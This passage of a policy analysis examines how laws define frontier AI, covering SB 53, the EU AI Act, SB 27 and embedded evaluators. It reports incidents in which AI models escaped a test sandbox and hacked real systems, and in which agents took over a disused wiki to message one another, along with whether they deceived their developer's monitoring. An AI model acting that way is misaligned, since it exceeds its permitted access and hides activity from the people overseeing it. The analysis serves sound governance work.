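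One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) introduced as the company's new flagship. OpenAI first called the other, more capable model a "pre-release model", then said on 28 July that it was an internal research prototype the company had never meant to release. A definition limited to released models would therefore have covered Sol but not the prototype, which TNW reports OpenAI considered chiefly responsible.

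California's SB 53 covers the two models only if each took more than 10^26 operations to train. OpenAI has not published the figure for either, so nobody outside the company can confirm Sam McCandlish's statement that the incident fell outside the rules because they rely on the 10^26 threshold alone.

Even if the models were above the threshold, OpenAI arguably did not have to report the incident. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and Arnold and Llerena point out that three of them require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to a catastrophe as the law defines it. Nobody was hurt in July. The remaining kind needs no injury, but it has several conditions, and an incident has to meet all of them:

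- The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena think this is arguable. The models did bypass restrictions, but they may simply have tried every available way to complete the task, and published accounts do not show whether they tried to hide what they were doing.
- The model did this outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour. This condition is probably met, since OpenAI was testing for hacking ability in a closed environment and apparently did not plan for an attack on a real company.
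- The incident showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This is the hardest condition to meet, because the financial damage was limited and the link to a future mass-casualty event is indirect.

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* interprets the exclusion for tests more broadly, as covering the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. Under either reading, lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 might have brought the models under the law, but OpenAI would still have had a good argument, based on the definition of an incident, for not disclosing what happened.

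Arnold and Llerena also object that the conditions come in the wrong order, because an official often cannot tell whether a model deceived its developer, or whether the risk of catastrophe has risen, without the details that a report is supposed to provide. The required report contains little more than the date and a short summary, and it goes to the state's emergency services office, not to the public.

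New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words as California, so the same doubts apply to their laws. New York's law also had not yet taken effect in July.

**The EU AI Act** is clearer. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. OpenAI did inform the EU's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models. Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*), but it applies only to models on the market. Sol's involvement is therefore probably important, because OpenAI could have argued that it had no duty to report if the prototype had acted alone.

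The Act's exemption for research and testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reports that nobody is sure how it applies when a model leaves a supposedly closed test and affects real systems. By September, the July breach and a similar incident at Anthropic had led lawmakers and legal experts to ask whether the Act should be updated.

In September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had taken over a disused German wiki for two months that spring, publishing about 18,000 posts and using the site to message one another. The company filed an incident report with the European Commission, which would not say when it received the report. Under the Code of Practice, signatories have five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Nobody had shown that the agents stole anything or caused measurable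 harm, so TNW saw no obvious deadline for such an incident. The Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking these rules only since August 2026.

**The federal framework** has a classified threshold, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would have covered either model.

OpenAI's safety framework has a "critical" threshold for cyber ability, and Fortune (2026) asked whether the models had met it. One expert thought they had, on a plain reading of the framework, though the wording is vague enough to dispute. OpenAI did not answer but promised a technical report.

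### OpenAI's request to California

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. It wanted the law to require companies to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

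If California also required companies to report what this monitoring found, it would address the July incident much better than it would by lowering the compute threshold. Officials would only have to show that a model had entered a system without permission, whether or not the company had planned to release the model. They would not have to prove deception or wait for someone to be injured. Arnold and Llerena propose a similar but broader rule, which would require a report when an event is unexpected, reveals advanced abilities in a field such as biology or hacking, or exposes a failure of safety or security.

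Critics suspected that OpenAI also wanted to hinder its competitors. OpenAI had said that its new safeguards required "substantial engineering work", a meaningful amount of computing and costly delays to its research. Darren Kimura, a chief executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought that smaller companies might not be able to absorb such costs. His concern is a good reason to limit the most expensive requirements to large developers, as SB 53 already does with its framework, but a weak reason to exempt anyone from reporting a break-in, since writing a report costs little.

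OpenAI also showed that a company can act on an internal model before release. That month it announced that Astra, a forthcoming model, had reached a critical threshold for cyber ability, and it paused some internal work with the model until stronger security controls were in place.

State Senator Scott Wiener told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong but did not regard the work as finished.

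### Evaluators inside the companies

Every reporting rule depends on someone noticing the incident. Outside researchers found the German wiki, not OpenAI or any regulator. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic reviewed its records only after the events at OpenAI prompted it to, and found that its models had had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs and had hacked real websites in three of them. KQED notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed such failures by July, but others may have had them too.

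Putting outsiders inside the company can improve the chances of noticing. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, workspace and access to its internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes this access as similar to an employee's. The aim is for evaluators to understand the company's systems almost as well as the company does. Evaluators should not hold equity in the company they examine. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

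OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

Neither arrangement depends on a release date. METR can examine a model like Model 2 while staff are using it, whether or not Anthropic ever sells it. Nobody has to establish first how much compute it took to train. Evaluators can also look at how the company uses a model, which they could not learn from testing the finished product.

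Anthropic's terms have become better for evaluators. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement. They saw only the internal version of the August risk report, and Anthropic could have redacted their review or blocked its publication, though it did neither. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions under the new agreement.

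In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement about what it means.

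The arrangements are also voluntary, and six people can examine only part of a large company's work. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, has argued that access is not enough without expert evaluators and tests that others can repeat. 机器之心 reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that developers wait several days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research, so that evaluators have time to test it first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also calls for legislation to include embedded evaluators, which would extend the arrangement to companies that have not volunteered.

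### What companies can reasonably keep confidential

Developers give two main reasons for secrecy about internal models. Some details would help criminals or hostile governments, and others, such as how a company trains its models and how much compute it uses, are commercially valuable. Anthropic told METR that its November redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Withholding such information is partly a safety measure, because if AI is already advancing too fast for people to control safely, publishing the best training methods would make the problem worse.

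The argument is convincing for training methods and for the details of a successful attack, but much less so for overall results. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought that figure more likely to be too high than too low, but it also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Publishing that number could help a legislator decide whether to act without helping a competitor build a better model.

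Companies have also shown that they can publish more than they used to. When Jakub Pachocki released OpenAI's pretraining losses, he acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's progress, but he thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed that concern (quoted in Mowshowitz). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regularly publishing how much of a company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power.

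Companies can share information with the government without revealing it to competitors. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could submit periodic reports under clear confidentiality rules, and that officials could let them combine or anonymise some details. Arnold and Llerena still favour making as much public as possible, because outside experts, including employees of OpenAI's competitors, raised many of the most useful questions about the July breach.

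A company could reasonably withhold an internal model's design, training data and compute from the public. It could still disclose that the model exists, roughly how capable it is, what staff use it for and whether anyone independent has tested it. Anthropic voluntarily disclosed some of this about Model 2 in August, without explaining how it had built the model.

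## Combining the tests and keeping them up to date

Each way of defining frontier AI leaves out some systems that another would include, so lawmakers usually combine two or more tests. A rule covers fewer models than any single test would if a model has to meet all of them, and more if it has to meet only one. California's SB 1047 went from the broader form to the narrower one within a few months in 2024.

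The tests also become usable at different times: compute before training, test results after it, and user numbers only after release. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a duty cannot sensibly begin before anyone can tell whom it covers. For example, a rule about handling training data can't depend on how many users the model later attracts. One solution is to give each duty its own test. A law could use planned compute to determine who must protect a model from theft during training, and user numbers to determine who must monitor it after release.

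Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to start from the purpose of the rule. If the aim is to protect start-ups, they can exempt small companies. If it is to prevent misuse of a particular ability, they can use test results for that ability. If it is to limit harm that grows with use, they can count users. The EU's Digital Services Act does this by putting extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

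### Compute as a first filter

In a two-stage filter, an easy test selects models for a closer look, and a more demanding test determines which of them get the heavier duties. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) concludes that compute is "at best used as an initial filter". Bommasani and colleagues reached the same conclusion four months later.

For the second stage, most companies' safety frameworks use capability thresholds, which the Forum considers an effective compromise. Thresholds based directly on risk would be better in principle. Aviation regulators, for example, can set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have decades of accident data and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers have neither advantage. Bommasani and colleagues also find capability tests promising but ask which evaluations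 a regulator could trust. They suggest looking to the government institutes' tests for guidance and using outside auditors to hold companies to the same standard.

The EU's AI Act works roughly like a two-stage filter, because the developer of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations can try to show that it is less capable than the leading models. California's SB 53 has no second stage for models, so one trained with more than 10^26 operations remains a frontier model however it performs on capability tests. The law's other test, revenue, applies to companies.

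A mistake in the first stage is hard to correct, since nobody tests the models it leaves out. The first-stage threshold should therefore be lower than one that imposes heavy duties by itself. The first stage can also include several questions that are easy to answer, such as whether the developer used biological data or another model's outputs, and select any model for which at least one answer is yes.

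Someone also has to apply the filter honestly. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI rule in New York under which companies decided for themselves whether they were covered. Very few reported anything, and outsiders could not tell which of the others were breaking the rule. A regulator can reduce this problem by requiring a short notice from every developer near the threshold, including those that think they fall below it.

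Developers could game the first stage by keeping a training run just under the threshold or choosing a favourable way to count. The second stage has a different weakness. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that if finding a dangerous ability brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look for one. A two-stage rule can avoid this by requiring the test for every model that the first stage selects.

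### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply frontier rules to companies at the frontier. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They present the figure as an illustration. They estimate that five to ten American firms were producing frontier systems when they wrote.

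Ball and Ramakrishnan compare how American regulators treat drugs and banks. Regulators approve drugs one product at a time, because what a drug maker does after a pill leaves the factory rarely makes that pill more dangerous. They supervise banks as institutions, because a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe financial product risky. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks, because a widely used model needs continuous monitoring and a fault in one of a developer's systems can spread to others, for example if a badly behaved model helps to train its successor.

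Some risks don't come from any single model. A company might fail to guard a valuable training method that a foreign government then steals, or it might hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might also run hundreds of small models together, each far below any compute threshold. A rule that applies to the company can deal with all of these.

It also avoids having to define a "new" model. Developers constantly fine-tune models, combine them and give them new tools, so a law that requires a report on each new model has to say how much change makes a model new. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have the company report at regular intervals on any major new ability or dangerous tendency in the systems it is training, storing or running. The company would also report between those dates if it made a decision likely to increase capability substantially.

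Three weeks earlier, Bommasani and colleagues had cautioned against generic tests of company size. DeepSeek had shown that a small company could build an influential and potentially risky model, and even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were fairly small by conventional measures such as number of employees. Such tests could also cover huge companies in other industries that were only experimenting with AI.

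A test based on AI research spending addresses the second point well, because a supermarket chain with $50 billion in revenue and a small AI team would not come near $1 billion in such spending. It also covers the leading American developers, which have few employees but spend heavily on computing. It would miss an efficient developer that builds a leading model for less. A lower spending threshold would help, but it would have to keep falling as training becomes more efficient.

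SB 53's $500 million revenue test is the kind of generic measure that Bommasani and colleagues warned about. Legislators added the test, originally set at $100 million, to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, according to the California Assembly. It applies only to companies that have already passed the compute threshold, so it doesn't bring in a supermarket with high revenue, but it does leave out a well-funded developer with little revenue.

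A company could try to escape a spending test by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan say courts and regulators have long dealt with this tactic, for instance through the common-control tests in banking law. They add that an attempt would be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier. SB 53 already counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates.

Ball and Ramakrishnan take a different objection more seriously, which is that a rule for the biggest companies won't be enough if models well behind the frontier become able to help someone make a biological weapon. They still think the rule would be necessary, because the most advanced systems would pose risks of their own, but they admit they have no very good answer for less advanced models. They mainly suggest investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack. So a developer trigger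 is a good basis for supervising the leading companies, but it doesn't guarantee that systems built elsewhere are safe.

### SB 27's double condition

California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, combines a developer test with a compute test. Senator Josh Becker introduced it on 7 December 2026, the same day as AB 1, and it is only a proposal (Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*). *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that the bill's main limits apply to a "very large frontier developer", meaning a company that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development over the past 12 months, including computing and staff pay, and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations.

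From April 2027, such a company could use only a certain share of its computing for frontier research. It would also have to wait a set period after finishing a new model before using it to automate that research. The bill leaves both figures blank. The waiting period would apply whether or not the company releases the model, so the bill covers internal use, which most rules tied to release do not cover.

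Lifland and colleagues support SB 27 and have advised one of its sponsors, which makes their criticisms of its scope more telling. They expect companies to look for several ways round it:

- **Smaller models.** The waiting period covers only models above 10^25 operations, so a company could do its research with newer models trained just below that figure.
- **Spending that doesn't count.** The $1 billion refers to research on models above 10^25, so a company that moved its work to smaller models might stop qualifying at all.
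- **Counting methods.** Each developer chooses how to measure its operations, and one with many types of chip could assign them so that its research share looked small.
- **Outsourcing.** A start-up could use a large developer's newest model for AI research without waiting, and the results might find their way back to the developer.

How much the first gap matters depends on how fast training is improving. Lifland and colleagues think that a new model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations could probably already beat the older, larger models that a company would be allowed to use. Ho and colleagues estimate that training efficiency improves sixfold a year, or about 2.4-fold in six months, so a new model trained with 10^25 operations would match a six-month-old one trained with about 2.4 × 10^25. At the rumoured tenfold yearly rate, it would match one trained with about 3.2 × 10^25. At neither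 rate would it match a six-month-old model trained with 10^26, so Lifland and colleagues' claim holds only if the company's best older model was fairly small or efficiency is improving even faster. Because efficiency keeps improving, removing the exemption, as they recommend, is safer than relying on the estimate.

The bill also would not require independent verification of companies' computing reports until October 2028, 18 months after the limit on research computing begins.

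### Who can change a definition

A combined test still goes out of date, as U.S. export controls on computer hardware did. In the 1990s, these controls defined a supercomputer by how many million theoretical operations it could perform per second. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* recounts how ordinary computers soon passed the limit and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

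**The European Union** gives its regulator the most freedom. The European Commission can amend the 10^25 threshold and add to the benchmarks and indicators as algorithms and hardware improve. It does this through delegated acts, which take effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The Act itself defines high capability as matching the most advanced models, so the Commission can change what counts as evidence of it without rewriting the law.

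**California** lets its regulator recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on "whether and how to update" SB 53's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, as quoted in Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025). Earlier drafts let the attorney general change the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators removed that power to meet opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

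An annual review is slow for a compute threshold. At the sixfold rate, the compute needed to reach a given ability falls to a sixth between reviews, before the legislature has begun to debate a bill. Legislators can also act without waiting for the department, as AB 1's sponsor did by introducing it before the first review was due.

**A federal standards body** could maintain one definition of "frontier" for several laws at once. The Center for Data Innovation argues that the legal definition should change as the frontier advances, and one proposal is for CAISI, the US government's testing centre, to maintain it. CAISI already evaluates leading models, so it could update the definition in response to test results as well as training compute. Laws that referred to its definition would all change together. But CAISI belongs to an administration that has refused to publish its own framework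 for reviewing frontier models. States that adopted a CAISI definition would need some assurance that it would publish the reasons for its decisions, and a fallback in case it stopped updating the definition.

Federal law normally requires an agency that changes a definition to publish its proposal, take comments, respond to them and then wait 30 to 60 days before the new rule takes effect. A White House review of economically important rules typically adds several months. An agency can skip some of these steps for "good cause", as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived the 30-day wait for restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. Congress can also shorten the process or set a deadline when it writes the law.

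The agency must also have legal authority to make the change. Since *Loper Bright*, it can no longer count on courts to accept its reading of an unclear statute. If Congress had copied the capability test in the May 2024 version of SB 1047 without naming an agency to work out the equivalent compute for later years, a developer could challenge any figure an agency chose.

Congress can't solve this by letting an agency define frontier AI however it likes, because the nondelegation doctrine requires a statute to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The requirement has been easy to meet, and the Supreme Court has used the doctrine to strike down only two statutes, both in 1935. But in a 2019 dissent Justice Gorsuch proposed a stricter version, under which Congress would make all the relevant policy decisions and agencies would fill in the details. The newer major questions doctrine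 requires clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides something of great economic or political importance. These doctrines restrict Congress and federal agencies, while state legislatures have their own rules on delegation.

A safer law would state the purpose of the definition, name the agency, and explicitly let it change both the threshold and the measure. It would also list what the agency must consider, such as test results, training efficiency and number of users. A court would then have a principle to apply, and the agency could abandon compute if it stopped being useful.

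### California's recommendations of November 2026

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, counts the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape California's approach for years, along with how detailed companies' safety frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. It describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. If so, a definition that leaves out a type of system also leaves legislators with less evidence about whether to include it next time.

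The state published its own recommendations eight days later, and they go well beyond SB 53's reliance on disclosure. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says that the state, not companies, should set baseline standards for "all AI companies" and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. The recommendations would also let officials order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

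Read literally, "all AI companies" would include developers far below SB 53's threshold. Such a broad scope would suit simple duties, like reporting a serious incident, but independent testing of every model would need many more evaluators than exist. Newsom has ordered agencies to speed up work on two new laws that could increase the supply of evaluators. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors.

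Mowshowitz reports that AB 1 and SB 27 carry out the state's recommendations and in places go further, but that their meaningful restrictions apply only to frontier companies. The wider baseline would therefore need separate legislation. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to start working with the legislature on the recommendations in January.

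### Six invented systems and five tests

The six systems and all the figures below are invented to show how much the choice of test changes the list. One large company, which spends $4 billion a year on frontier research, makes the large new model, the chatbot and the internal-only model. A more efficient rival makes the leading model, the best on the market.

| System | Training compute | General score | Developer's yearly frontier research spending | Dangerous-capability result |
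|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large new model | 3 × 10^26 | 66 | $4 billion | 4 of 10 network attacks |
| Leading model | 6 × 10^25 | 75 | $700 million | 9 of 10 network attacks |
| Distilled model | 2 × 10^24 | 63 | $30 million | 6 of 10 network attacks |
| Chatbot, 18 months old, 100 million users | 2 × 10^25 | 48 | $4 billion | 1 of 10 network attacks |
| Biological model | 5 × 10^23 | None | None (university) | Designs a dangerous change to a virus |
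| Internal-only model | 8 × 10^25 | 78 | $4 billion | 9 of 10 network attacks |

The one-year rule covers any model that scores above 60, the best result among models in wide use for at least a year. The developer trigger covers every system made by a company that spends more than $1 billion a year on frontier research. The dangerous-capability test covers any model that succeeds in at least 5 of 10 network attacks or can make the change to the virus. All five tests are assumed to apply before release, although many real rules do not.

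| System | 10^26 line | 10^25 line | One-year rule | Developer trigger | Dangerous-capability test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large new model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Leading model | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Distilled model | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chatbot | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Biological model | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Internal-only model | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
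| **Systems covered** | **1** | **4** | **4** | **3** | **4** |

The 10^26 line covers only the large new model, which is poor at hacking, and misses all four systems with a dangerous ability. Lowering the line to 10^25 adds two of those four and the chatbot. The developer trigger misses the best model on the market because its maker is efficient, the weakness Bommasani and colleagues saw with DeepSeek. A $100 million spending threshold, as in AB 1, would cover that company.

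A two-stage filter with its first threshold at 10^25 would send four systems for testing, and the tests would show that two of them, the leading model and the internal-only model, were dangerous. The distilled model and the biological model would also have failed, but they would never be tested, so the regulator would miss half of the dangerous systems even though all its test results would be accurate.

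A rule covering any system that meets either the 10^25 line or the dangerous-capability test would include all six. But applying it would require running the expensive test on every model in the world. Simple questions can identify most of the same systems. If the first stage also selects models trained on a covered model's outputs or on high-risk biological data, it picks out all six before any testing. The question about outputs would also select many harmless models, so it needs to be limited to models above a minimum level of ability, which a short automated test could check.

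Both the 10^25 compute threshold and the developer trigger cover the chatbot, but, as with GPT-4o, tests for hacking and weapons would not show how it treats vulnerable users. A criterion based on user numbers would still cover the chatbot if a later version took less compute to train, and would indicate the need to test how it treats those users.

Current laws would cover fewer of these systems. SB 53 would treat only the large new model as a frontier model, and the EU's main duties would probably apply only to that model, the leading model and the chatbot.

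### A procedure for a safety analyst

An analyst choosing which systems to examine doesn't have to use a legal definition of frontier AI. For example, a government department might want to know whether AI lets an unskilled person break into a small company's network.

1. **State the harm.** Write down who could do what to whom, and how serious it would have to be. "Cyber risk" is too vague to test. "A person with no hacking experience takes control of a small company's network within a week" tells the analyst what to measure and when to stop.

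2. **List the systems that could cause it.** Do this before consulting any definition of frontier AI. Here the list includes closed models with their safeguards bypassed, open-weight models, older models that remain available, and agents that combine a modest model with good hacking tools. It should also include internal models if thieves could steal them or if they have internet access.

3. **Apply a cheap filter that fits the harm.** For hacking, a short automated test or published cyber scores are better than training compute. For biological tools, ask about purpose and training data, and for harm to users, start with the number of users. Compute is most useful when the model doesn't exist yet.

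4. **Sample below the filter.** Test some of the systems it left out, chosen at random. If the analyst tests n of them and finds no dangerous ones, the largest share p that could plausibly be dangerous comes from (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n. With 30 clean results, up to about 10 per cent of the remaining systems could still be dangerous, at 95 per cent confidence. Among 300 systems, that is as many as 30. The analyst should add the most widely used systems and any with worrying training data, but report them separately, because the formula works only for a random sample. If even one system fails, the filter is too narrow and needs changing.

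5. **State which systems the conclusion covers.** Name the models and versions, the tools they had, how long they could reason and whether their safeguards were on. A study of five closed models with safeguards supports a conclusion about those five models. It doesn't support the claim that "current AI" can't help an unskilled attacker, because the attacker can download a different model.

6. **Set a review date.** At a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, the compute needed for a given ability halves in just under five months, so a filter based on compute needs checking at least that often. If only closed models can carry out the attack today, the recent open-weight lag of three to seven months suggests retesting open-weight models within three. A major update, a better set of hacking tools or a real incident should bring the date forward.
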